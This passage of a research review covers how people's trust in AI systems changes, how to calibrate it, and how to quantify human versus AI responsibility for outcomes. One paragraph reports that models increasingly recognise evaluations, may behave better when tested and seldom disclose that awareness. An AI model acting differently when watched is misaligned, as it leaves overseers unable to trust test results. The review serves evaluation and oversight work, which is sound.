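Most people's trust fluctuated in the early trials and then levelled off. Guo and Yang conclude that a first failure can lower trust substantially, while a failure after long experience may hardly affect it. They also cite experiments by Desai and colleagues (2013) and Rossi and colleagues (2017) in which the timing of a robot's errors affected trust.

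There is less evidence on how trust recovers. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) traces one person who used a chatbot for legal tasks. The person's estimated trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, had reached 0.88 when the researchers secretly inserted a flaw into an answer, and it then fell to 0.65. Four steps later, after a corrected answer and an explanation, it had risen to 0.74, recovering less than 40% of the loss. A single session can't show how far trust usually recovers, or whether this person's trust would have risen further the next day.

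### The Beta model

Guo and Yang turn the older findings into a formula that predicts a person's trust from the system's record. They use a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over values between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its average is α / (α + β). In effect, α is the number of points in the system's favour and β is the number against it.

1. Choose starting values for α and β to represent the person's trust before any experience of the system.
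2. After each success, add a fixed weight *s* to α.
3. After each failure, add a fixed weight *f* to β.
4. Predict the person's trust as α / (α + β).

Suppose a person starts with 8 points for the system and 2 against, and that *s* is 1 and *f* is 3.

| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After one success | 9 | 2 | 0.82 |
| After one failure instead | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
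| After 20 successes and 2 failures | 28 | 8 | 0.78 |
| The same record, if *f* were 1 | 28 | 4 | 0.88 |

The system was right in 91% of the 22 cases, but the person trusts it slightly less than before she used it. After one failure at the start, the system would need 12 successes in a row for her trust to return to 0.80.

Part of the sharp fall in her trust can be explained without overreaction. She already expected the system to do well, so a failure gives her more information than a success does. Even with equal weights, a first failure would lower her trust by 0.07, while a first success would raise it by only 0.02.

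A better sign of how someone treats failures is the level at which their trust settles. If the system is right with probability *r*, the model's prediction approaches

*r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

With equal weights this is *r*, so trust ends up matching accuracy. With a weight of 1 for correct answers and 3 for errors, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75, however long the person uses it. Whether this gap is a mistake depends on the stakes. A nurse may have good reason to count a missed case of sepsis three times as heavily as a correct alert.

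The order of events has no lasting effect on trust in this model, although an early error does more damage at the time. If both failures come first, trust drops to 0.50 and climbs back to 0.78. If they come last, it rises to 0.93 and then drops to 0.78. The model is wrong about this if first impressions stick. An evaluator could test this by comparing users who saw the same number of errors in a different order.

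### Fitting the weights, and where the model fails

Guo and Yang estimate four numbers for each person: the two starting values and the two weights. They begin with people who have already used the system and rated their trust after every case, and find the four numbers that make each person's ratings most probable. The spread of these numbers across people then serves as a first guess about anyone new. A new user rates their trust during a short training session, and Guo and Yang estimate four numbers that fit those ratings and are also plausible given the earlier users. They repeat the calculation whenever the person gives another rating. Between ratings, the method predicts trust from the system's successes and failures alone.

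To test the method, Guo and Yang left out one of the 39 people at a time and predicted that person's trust from the other 38. The person gave a rating after each of the first ten trials and after every tenth trial after that. The typical error (the root mean square error) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, though Guo and Yang ran one of them without the behavioural data it normally uses. The new model's error rose to 0.085 with a rating every 25 trials instead of every ten. Guo and Yang did not compare the model with the simplest forecast, that trust stays where the person last reported it. That forecast might do nearly as well for people whose trust soon levels off.

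For most participants, *f* was larger than *s*, but the model didn't fit everyone. Four people, whom Guo and Yang call "disbelievers", reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did. Others, the "oscillators", reported trust that kept rising and falling long after the model predicted it would settle. The model can therefore have a low average error and still be useless for predicting some users' trust.

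The model also assumes that the system's ability never changes and that the user learns at once whether each output was right. Both assumptions are often false in the workplace. If a system is right 90% of the time but its user notices only half of its mistakes, it will seem to her to be right 95% of the time. With weights of 1 and 3, her trust would settle at 0.86 instead of 0.75. Users also hear about errors from each other, which a model of one person and one machine leaves out. *TIP* (2023) addresses this for teams of several people and robots, using ideas from online reputation systems, where a buyer can learn about a seller from earlier customers.

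### Comparing a person's trust with an estimate of the system

To calibrate trust, an evaluator needs to predict how much people trust a system and keep an up-to-date estimate of how much it deserves that trust. Ding and colleagues built a testbed that logs both. Fifteen people, five per task, used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, for 144 logged steps in total. After each answer, participants accepted or rejected it and gave four ratings, which the software combined into a trust score. A hidden researcher inserted flaws and recorded them, which lowered a separate score for how much the chatbot deserved trust. The screen displayed a warning when the two scores differed by more than a set threshold, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.08 depending on the task.

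The researchers lowered the chatbot's score because of a flaw 25 times, and in 16 of those cases the person's trust score did not change. When trust was too high and a warning appeared without any further help, the trust score also stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. The warning told people to verify the output carefully because the system can make mistakes, but most of them presumably knew that already.

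These findings from 15 people are observations about a prototype, and the scores themselves are questionable. The chatbot's starting score was 0.925, its mark on a general knowledge test, so all 15 sessions began with a diagnosis of too little trust before the participant had typed anything. Accepting or rejecting an answer made up about 85% of the fused trust score, so that score mostly measures reliance. Ding and colleagues found that correcting an answer narrowed the gap between the person's trust and the chatbot's score in all six cases of excessive trust. But each correction raised the chatbot's score by design, and the person's trust fell in only some of these cases. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show which remedies work.

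*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses a contextual bandit, rather than a measure of the person's attitude, to signal when to trust the AI. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options based on the circumstances and adjusts later choices according to the results. Here it estimates the best answer from the facts of the case, the person's opinion and the AI's opinion. If the AI's opinion matches that estimate, the signal is to trust the AI in that case.

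They ran three such algorithms on data from older experiments and report rewards 10% to 38% higher. In one dataset, 21 endoscopists had diagnosed bowel growths from videos with an AI's help. Their final diagnoses were right in about 85% of cases, and the best algorithm was right in 96%. In another, 1,169 people had predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. In one group, people with an AI were right 64% of the time, the AI alone 70% and the best algorithm 94%.

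A jump from 70% to 94% on a question about romance is suspicious. The AI was right in exactly 70% of trials at all three levels of agreement, which suggests that participants judged the same small set of profiles repeatedly. The algorithm could then have learned the answers instead of learning when to trust. A different algorithm also performed best on each dataset, and choosing the wrong one would have made decisions worse. On the endoscopy data, one of the three was right only 75% of the time, compared with 80% for doctors working unaided. The method needs quick and accurate feedback on every decision, and Henrique and Santos have not yet tested it with live users.

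Another weakness of their measure of miscalibration is that it includes errors that no choice between the person's answer and the AI's could have prevented. The measure is the difference between the best possible total reward and the actual one. For the weld inspector, that would be 163 cases out of 1,000, including the 60 in which she and the AI were both wrong.

### What users of a coding agent do as they gain experience

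Laboratory sessions last an hour, so they reveal little about how months of use change people's trust. The best field evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for approval of each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

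Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops.

The agent may have earned this trust. When Anthropic's own staff used it, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The longest turns also grew steadily, without a jump at each new model, which is consistent with users gradually coming to trust a tool they already had. But the study did not measure trust or count how many auto-approved actions were mistakes.

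Another explanation is habit. Clicking "yes" hundreds of times is tedious, and the paid testers in Anthropic's later experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. But boredom alone should also have reduced interruptions, which did not fall.

Anthropic favours a third reading, that people change how they supervise. New users check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. The switch to auto-approval would then explain some of the rise in interruptions, but probably not all of it. Auto-approval doubles from 20% to 40% of sessions, while interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns. If the interruption rate in each mode stayed fixed, the switch would produce that rise only if people interrupted 21% of turns under auto-approval and 1% under manual approval. A difference that large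 seems unlikely. Experienced users may also watch more closely or, as Anthropic suggests, give the agent harder tasks.

An interruption does not always mean that the user caught an error. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

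Self-selection could produce the same curve without any user changing their behavior. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 12 of the 20 and 18 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the auto-approval rate rises from 20% among new users to 40% among experienced ones. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such people may have been unusually willing to delegate from the start. An analyst could check this by comparing the same users' early and late sessions.

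A change in supervision style, with some self-selection, fits the figures best. They don't show whether the new style is effective. Planting errors in the sessions of both new and experienced users would test this, since experienced users may interrupt often but at the wrong moments. The pattern may also be specific to programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works.

### Noticing that trust is out of date

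An update can make a system worse at a particular job even if it is better in general, and people who have used the old version for years may be slow to notice. In the Beta model, each new outcome counts for less as experience builds up. Suppose the person who started at 0.80, with weights of 1 and 3, has seen 500 outputs at 85% accuracy, and her trust is now 0.66. An update then lowers accuracy to 75%. Her trust falls to 0.63 after 100 more outputs and to 0.57 after 500 more, about halfway to the 0.50 at which it will eventually settle. It will fall more slowly if she misses some errors.

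Re-testing after each update is much faster. The evaluator draws 100 new cases at random, has an expert establish the right answers, and counts the system's errors. At 85% accuracy there should be about 15 errors, and at 75% about 25. If the evaluator treats 22 or more errors as a sign that accuracy has fallen, they will be wrong about 4% of the time when it is still 85%, and will detect a fall to 75% about 79% of the time.

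Spot checks of 20 cases are much weaker. An alarm at five or more errors would sound falsely 17% of the time and still miss the fall 41% of the time. Other questions need more cases than the basic test:

| What the evaluator wants to detect | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| A fall from a well-established 85% to 75% | about 100 |
| A fall from a well-established 85% to 80% | about 340 |
| A difference between two versions (85% and 75%), each tested on different cases | about 250 per version |
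| The same difference, with both versions tested on the same cases | about 155 |

These figures are based on a false alarm rate of about 5% and a roughly 80% chance of detecting the change. The last figure also assumes that only the old version is right in 15% of cases and only the new one in 5%. That comparison needs the fewest cases, but it requires access to the old version.

Someone who repeats the 100-case test every month has an almost 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it makes sense to draw a second sample before acting on an alarm. If the maker can change the system without notice, testing on a fixed schedule is safer than waiting for an announcement. Comparing the test results with users' estimates of the system's accuracy shows whether their trust is out of date.

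The maker's own tests before release are a weaker guide than they used to be, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more generally that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Cases from ordinary use are therefore better for re-testing than a special test set, because they give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

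### Adjusting trust during use

If trust pushes people towards predictable mistakes, an AI system could try to correct for it as they work. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an initial judgement, saw a simulated AI's advice and stated confidence, gave a final answer, learned the right one, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

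Trust predicted whether people then accepted the AI's advice. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher. Across trust levels, the correlation between trust and the switch rate was between .80 and .95. This isn't directly comparable with the .25 that Spillner and colleagues found, because Srinivasan and Thomason averaged many decisions at each level of trust, which removes most of the random variation in individual decisions.

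They then adapted the AI's behaviour to the person's last trust rating. The AI added an explanation supporting its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. They measured inappropriate reliance by adding the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, counting only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, the counter-arguments reduced inappropriate reliance by 19% to 36% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%.

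Showing explanations every time worked less well, and showing supporting explanations on every case made the doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance, so some of the benefit of counter-arguments may come from slowing people down. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust, and it was untrue because the AI did no extra computation.

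The headline figures probably overstate what a workplace would gain, because they apply only to moments when trust was extreme. Improvements across all disagreements were generally smaller. Each group had 30 people for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses. The comparison at moments of extreme trust is also not fully randomized. People were randomly assigned to the adaptive AI, but the explanations could change their trust, and therefore which of their later decisions counted as low-trust. If an explanation raises trust among people who are easily persuaded, the remaining low-trust decisions will come from people who are harder to persuade.

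The thresholds don't depend on whether the trust is deserved. A person who rates an excellent system 9 out of 10 would get counter-arguments she doesn't need. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the system's accuracy.

In practice, few people will rate their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating it from the history of the interaction, such as the AI's accuracy over the last five cases. The best estimates correlated with people's ratings at only about .51, and none of the methods was good at identifying moments of low or high trust. The Beta model had smaller errors, but Guo and Yang's participants kept supplying it with new ratings. Asking people for occasional ratings therefore seems unavoidable.

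### Enough trust for the task

Other researchers have studied how to repair trust after an error. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) summarises a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert, which found mixed results and no method that outperformed the others. Apologies work better soon after the error than later, explanations help less when the error was severe, and promises have no consistent effect.

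Webb and Hunt argue that repair is too narrow a goal, because trust can fall without any obvious error and the amount of trust a task requires changes from moment to moment. They propose "satisficing" trust, which means keeping it good enough for the task. A search team might let a slow rover map an empty building by itself. If an unreliable drone has to fly near civilians, the team can try to raise people's trust in it or give a person more control, which lowers the trust the task requires.

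There is little evidence for the full scheme. In an experiment by Webb and colleagues, 22 people each worked with two mobile robots, and some lost contact with the robots partway through. Changes in participants' trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. Movement might one day serve as a warning sign of changing trust without the need for a questionnaire, but the experiment did not test whether managing trust makes teams more successful.

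Asking only whether trust is sufficient is also risky, because a team may trust a robot enough to cooperate smoothly even though the robot doesn't deserve it. Webb and Hunt allow for "dampening" excessive trust, for example with timely warnings, but most of the warnings in the chatbot sessions drew no reply, which suggests that this is harder than it sounds.

Lowering the trust that a task requires is the more promising idea, because it doesn't depend on changing anyone's mind. For example, a hospital that receives a new version of its diagnostic software could have a second doctor read every scan the software marks as clear, until an expert has checked the first 100 cases. The doctors can still trust the software as much as before, and a mistake they miss is less likely to reach a patient.

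## Calculating how much of an outcome was due to the person

After an accident, investigators often want to know how much of the outcome was due to the person and how much to the AI system. This is called causal responsibility, and it is the easiest kind of responsibility to quantify. Some methods use a log of many decisions to calculate how much the person's actions vary when the AI's output stays the same. Others compare a single outcome with what would have happened if the person had acted differently. For the same event, one approach can give the person a score of 0 and the other a score of 1.

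### Entropy

The main method for repeated decisions uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because it takes the answer to one yes-or-no question to find out how it landed. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

To calculate entropy, you multiply the probability of each possible result by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add up the products and change the sign. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47 bits. Its result is less uncertain than a fair coin's because a guess of heads is usually right.

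Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. If the forecast mentions rain on half of all days, and a man takes an umbrella on exactly those days, a neighbour who hasn't seen the forecast has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether he'll take it, and one who has seen it has none. H(X|Y) is the average of the entropies of X for each value of Y, weighted by how often each value occurs.

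Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply this to shared decisions. If X is the person's action and Y is the AI's output, then

human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The share is 0 if the person always follows the AI, and 1 if the person's actions have no statistical connection to the AI's output. The general formula also accounts for the data the AI collects and how it analyses them, but this version is enough when the AI gives a yes-or-no output to a person who makes the final decision.

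### The weld inspector's share

The weld inspector's log of 1,000 cases contains all the data required for the formula. Suppose the AI classified 300 welds as defective and 700 as sound, and her final decision differed from the AI's classification for 39 of the 300 and 100 of the 700.

| AI's output | She decides "defective" | She decides "sound" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Defective" | 261 | 39 | 300 |
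| "Sound" | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Total | 361 | 639 | 1,000 |

1. Overall, she calls 36.1% of the welds defective. The entropy of her decisions is 0.944 bits.
2. When the AI says "defective", she departs from it 13% of the time, which leaves 0.557 bits.
3. When the AI says "sound", she departs from it 14.3% of the time, which leaves 0.592 bits.
4. The weighted average is 0.3 × 0.557 + 0.7 × 0.592, or 0.581 bits.
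5. Her share is 0.581 / 0.944, or about 62%.

She departed from the AI in only 13.9% of the cases, so her 62% share is not the fraction of cases she settled. Entropy rises steeply at first, so a few departures produce a large share. An inspector who departed from this AI in 1% of cases of each kind would have a share of about 9%.

The results are even odder at the extremes. An inspector who ignores the AI and tosses a coin has a share of 100%. One who always does the opposite of what the AI recommends has a share of 0%, because anyone who knows the AI's output can predict her decision perfectly.

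### Predicted shares and an experiment

Douer and Meyer also predict what the share should be when a perfectly rational person makes the best use of the AI. The prediction depends mainly on how sensitive the person and the system are. Sensitivity is how far apart the two kinds of case look on average, in standard deviations. A judge who treats the two kinds of error evenly is right about 69% of the time with a sensitivity of 1, and about 87% of the time with a sensitivity of 2.3.

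In the main example, the person's share falls below 20% when the system is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. The share is usually between 40% and 60% when both are equally good, and between 60% and 80% when both are equally poor. It is higher when both are poor because the system's advice is hardly worth following, so the person still relies mostly on their own judgement.

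Douer and Meyer give the example of a weapon that selects targets but needs an operator's consent to fire. They conclude that requiring a "human in the loop" can be misleading, since the operator may make the final decision on every shot and still contribute almost nothing to the outcome. The operator's share of the outcome is also the same whether they must approve each shot or can only stop it, provided they would make the same choices either way.

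*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the predictions on 60 students. Each student played a quality inspector and decided from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights overlapped, and Douer and Meyer varied the overlap to make half the students accurate and half inaccurate. A red or green square showed a classification system's verdict. Each student did 100 trials with a good system and 100 with a poor one, and the first 50 with each were practice.

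| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

Three of the four predictions were fairly close. The exception was the weak students with the strong system, who should have copied it almost every time but had nearly four times the predicted share. Their decisions reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square. When both the students and the system were strong, the students reached 2.6, better than the system alone, even though their share was again higher than predicted.

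A second experiment, with 30 weak students, compared the strong system with a version that had the same sensitivity but different priorities. The altered version caught 99.6% of the defective items but raised the alarm for 65% of the intact ones. The model predicted that the students' share would rise from 12% to 73%, because people have good reason to rely on their own judgment when a system's priorities differ from theirs. Their actual share rose from 43% to 85%.

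Across both experiments, the predicted and measured averages correlated at .98. This overstates the model's accuracy, because a correlation ignores errors that all go in the same direction, and the measured share was above the prediction in five of the six conditions. The task also suited the model unusually well because the students and the system used separate information about each item, whereas a radiologist and her software usually look at the same scan.

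The predicted share is still useful as a standard of comparison. A measured share of 46% means little by itself, but next to a prediction of 12% it shows that someone is overruling a system that they should mostly follow. (Anyone who calculates the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together, should take that formula from the 2018 paper. The 2019 paper subtracts H(X) by mistake.)

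### Where the human share misleads

The inspector's initial judgements provide a test of the formula. The AI could not have influenced them, so a measure of causal responsibility should give her 100%. Her initial judgement differed from the AI's output in 80 of the 300 "defective" cases and 200 of the 700 "sound" ones. The formula gives 0.855 / 0.981, or 87%.

The other 13% comes from the welds. A badly cracked weld looks defective to both the inspector and the AI, so their answers match more often than they would by chance, and the formula attributes the match to the AI. In the extreme case, a perfect inspector working in a different building from a perfect AI would have a share of zero.

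Douer and Meyer describe the share as the person's *unique* contribution, and in that sense the result is defensible, because the factory didn't need the inspector if the AI would have given the same answers. But the factory didn't need the AI either, and the formula credits the AI with all of the overlap.

An evaluator can estimate the AI's real influence more accurately by comparing the person's share with and without the AI's output. The inspector's share falls from 87% before she sees the output to 62% afterwards, a drop of 25 points. The Dane County bail trial allows a similar comparison because it randomly assigned whether the judge saw the risk score. Based on the trial's published counts, the judge's share was 91% with the score hidden and 83% with it shown. A court that had calculated only the 83% would have concluded that the score accounted for 17% of the decisions' uncertainty,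 but about half of that 17% was present even when the score was hidden.

The share also doesn't measure how good the person's decisions were. The inspector departed from the AI's output in 139 cases, correcting an error in 63 and introducing one in 76. If all 139 had been corrections, she would have been right in 98.9% of cases instead of 83.7%, but her share would still be 62%. A machine that reversed 39 of the AI's "defective" outputs and 100 of its "sound" ones, chosen at random, would also have a share of 62%, although it would be right only about 75% of the time.

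*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) takes the opposite approach and values a signal by how much it could reduce expected losses if used optimally. By that standard, the inspector's judgement is worth up to 20 correct answers per 1,000, which is how much the best rule for combining it with the AI's answers would improve on the AI alone. That figure and the 13 correct answers the factory currently loses because of the inspector are much more useful than the 62% to a manager deciding whether to keep the inspection step.

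Finally, the formula assumes that the person and the system stay the same throughout the log. If an inspector follows the AI more closely in the afternoon because she is tired, a share calculated over the whole day won't be accurate for either the morning or the afternoon. The remedy is to calculate the share separately for periods in which little changes, such as before and after a system update.

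*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) extends the approach to situations that change while the person is deciding. It replaces a fixed average with a measure of causation strength. In the test case, only a highly sensitive system influenced people much, and even then it was unlikely to sway people who were highly sensitive themselves. The person's causal responsibility also depended heavily on changes in their own abilities, for example through fatigue. Saad and Meyer call this a "Responsibility Cliff".

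### Judging a single past decision

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. The bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and its chief executive and both heads of its equities business resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be right. They can't use entropy to answer this, because a single event has no distribution of outcomes. They instead propose two other measures, an information share and a reasonableness score, and demonstrate them with an invented case.

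An alarm system and a person both examine an item that may be a "signal", such as a fraudulent payment. One item in five is a signal. The system's sensitivity is 2.0 and the person's is 1.5. The system raises the alarm for 69% of signals and 7% of other items. A correct decision gains 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a miss loses 20. (The paper once prints the value of a miss as 20, but its calculations use −20.) The alarm sounds, but what the person sees strongly suggests that the item is not a signal. The person rejects the alarm, and the item turns out to be a signal.

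The information share measures how much of the evidence came from the person:

1. Someone who knew only that the alarm had sounded would put the probability of a signal at 72%.
2. Someone who knew only what the person saw would put it at 1%.
3. Someone who combined both correctly would put it at 8%.
4. Douer and Meyer measure how far apart these estimates are with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The combined estimate is 0.58 from the estimate based on the alarm and 0.16 from the one based on the person's observation.
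5. The person's share is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or 79% before rounding.

Although the system was generally more accurate, the person supplied most of the information because this observation was unusually clear. The observation was also misleading, which the information share doesn't measure.

The reasonableness score compares the expected value of each action, given the combined probability of 8%:

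- accepting the alarm: 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4
- rejecting it: 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

An action's score is *e* raised to the power of its expected value, divided by the same quantity for the best action. Rejecting the alarm was the best action, so it scores 1. Accepting it scores e^(−16), which is practically zero. The person therefore made the right choice given the evidence but was unlucky, as would happen in about 8% of such cases.

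Like the benchmark of Guo and colleagues, the score rates a decision by what the person could have known at the time. However, it depends on the units of the payoffs, which is a serious flaw. Suppose that one point stands for $1,000. If an analyst enters the same payoffs in units of $10,000, the gap between the two actions shrinks from 16 to 1.6, and the score for accepting the alarm rises from almost zero to 0.20, even though the decision is the same. In units of $100,000, the score is 0.85, which makes a bad decision look nearly as reasonable as a good one.

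Economists who use this exponential formula normally include a scale factor, which they estimate from how consistently people choose the better option. Without a scale factor, reporting the expected loss directly is safer. Here, accepting the alarm would have been worse than rejecting it by 16 points, or equivalently $16,000.

The information share describes how an ideal reasoner would have combined the evidence, so it would still be 79% if the person had rejected the alarm without looking at the item. To calculate it, an investigator also needs to know what the person saw and how strongly that evidence supported each conclusion. Few workplaces record this, though an initial judgement with a confidence rating would be a rough substitute.

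### What would have happened otherwise

Another tradition starts from counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. The usual tool is a structural causal model, which lists the relevant variables and gives an equation for how each depends on the others. An analyst changes one variable, such as whether the doctor signed, and works through the equations to see whether the outcome changes.

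Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), use such models to define a degree of responsibility. If a party was a cause of the outcome, its degree is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party alone. A party that was not a cause gets 0.

Suppose two radiologists and an AI vote on whether to clear a scan, and the majority decides. They clear a scan that contains a tumour.

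- If the vote was 2–1, either of the two who voted to clear it could have changed the result alone. N is 0, so each has a degree of 1.
- If the vote was 3–0, no single change would have mattered. One other vote would have to change before a given vote became decisive, so N is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2.

The degrees add up to 2 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so they are not shares of a whole. Halpern's later paper *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) says that the degree does not behave like a probability. In its example, two voters control blocks of 8 and 3 votes, both cast for the winner. The larger block could have changed the result by itself, so it has a degree of 1. The smaller one would have been decisive only if the larger had split, say 4–4, so it has a degree of 1/2.

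Because the degrees don't have to add up to 1, people can't lower their own degree by sharing the work with others who are just as careless. In the planted-error test of Claude Code, the tester and the automated check both let through 110 dangerous commands. If they had guarded the same system, either could have stopped each of those commands, so both would have a degree of 1. A third reviewer who also approved the commands would have a degree of 1 too, without lowering the others' degrees.

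The weakness is that a person who makes the final decision gets a degree of 1 for every error. The weld inspector gets 1 for all 163 of her wrong decisions, because a different decision would have been right each time. The AI also gets 1 for the 27 cases in which its wrong output led her to abandon a right answer, since she never changed her mind when it agreed with her. In the 60 cases where she and the AI were both wrong from the start, we can't tell from the log whether a correct output would have changed her mind.

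Douer and Meyer reject the degree of responsibility as a measure for use in system design because it applies to one known set of actions. A designer needs the person's average contribution over future cases, where chance plays a part. This objection has little force for an investigation of a single event.

A more serious problem is that the answer depends on how the analyst builds the model. In a standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy is still the cause under Chockler and Halpern's definition. Her degree of responsibility is 1 if the analyst allows for the possibility that Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if the analyst rules this out because his aim is perfect. Lawyers for a driver and for the maker of the car's automatic brakes could dispute a similar choice.

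Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, since it ignores how much each party contributed. In their example, one person leaves 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear 999 pounds, another leaves 100 pounds, and the porch collapses. They give each person a degree of 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, because removing either load would have saved the porch.

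Their proposed remedy is to weight each party by the size of its contribution, but this still gives both people a degree of 1 in the porch example. If the porch could bear only 99 pounds, either load would be enough to break it, and the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) offers another refinement for machines with continuous inputs, such as speed or temperature. It accounts for how far an imagined change departs from what happened, instead of only counting the changes.

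### What each party knew or should have known

A doctor may cause a patient's death by prescribing a drug whose side effects nobody had discovered. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations they considered possible. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, one of whom has live bullets without knowing it. His degree of responsibility for the prisoner's death is 1, and the others' is 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

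The calculation can use what the person actually believed or what they ought to have believed. If the drug's side effects were well documented but the doctor had never read about them, his degree of blame is 0 if calculated from his actual beliefs and high if calculated from the beliefs he should have had. Which beliefs to use depends on professional duties, which cannot be determined from a causal model.

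*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) applies similar ideas to an AI that decides most cases and passes the hard ones to a person. The first question is whether introducing this arrangement was a mistake. An action's blameworthiness is how much it raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with some alternative action, or zero if it doesn't raise it. An organisation can then reduce this figure if the action saved time or money.

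Blameworthiness depends heavily on which alternative an action is compared with. The inspector is wrong in 16.3% of cases when she works with the AI, and was wrong in 25% of her initial judgements, so introducing the AI has a blameworthiness of zero compared with letting her work alone. The AI alone is wrong in 15% of cases, so keeping her as the final judge has a blameworthiness of 1.3 percentage points compared with letting the AI work alone.

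For individual errors, Qi and colleagues ask whether a person working alone would have made the same mistake, and whether the AI had passed the case to the person:

| Would the person alone have made the error? | Did the AI pass the case on? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The person |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on |
| No | No | The AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on |

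They tested the scheme on chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. A simple neural network made the diagnosis when it was confident and otherwise passed the X-ray to a stronger neural network standing in for a doctor.

The combined system made 158 errors. The stand-in doctor would have avoided 73 of them but was not given those X-rays. It would have got the other 85 wrong, but was given only 2 of those X-rays. Under the scheme, the doctor is therefore responsible for 2 errors, about 1%, and the AI and the designer are responsible for the other 156. The system's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure of accuracy, was 0.831, compared with 0.896 for the stand-in doctor alone.

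The 73 avoidable errors are the most useful result, because they show how many errors a better rule for passing cases on could prevent. Counting the 83 errors in the middle row of the table is harder to justify, because asking the doctor would have changed nothing, so the failure to ask did not cause them. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this seems counterintuitive but argue that a responsible AI should always consider that a person might help. That may be a good standard for designers, but it is a judgement about duties, and the 83 errors should not count as a causal finding.

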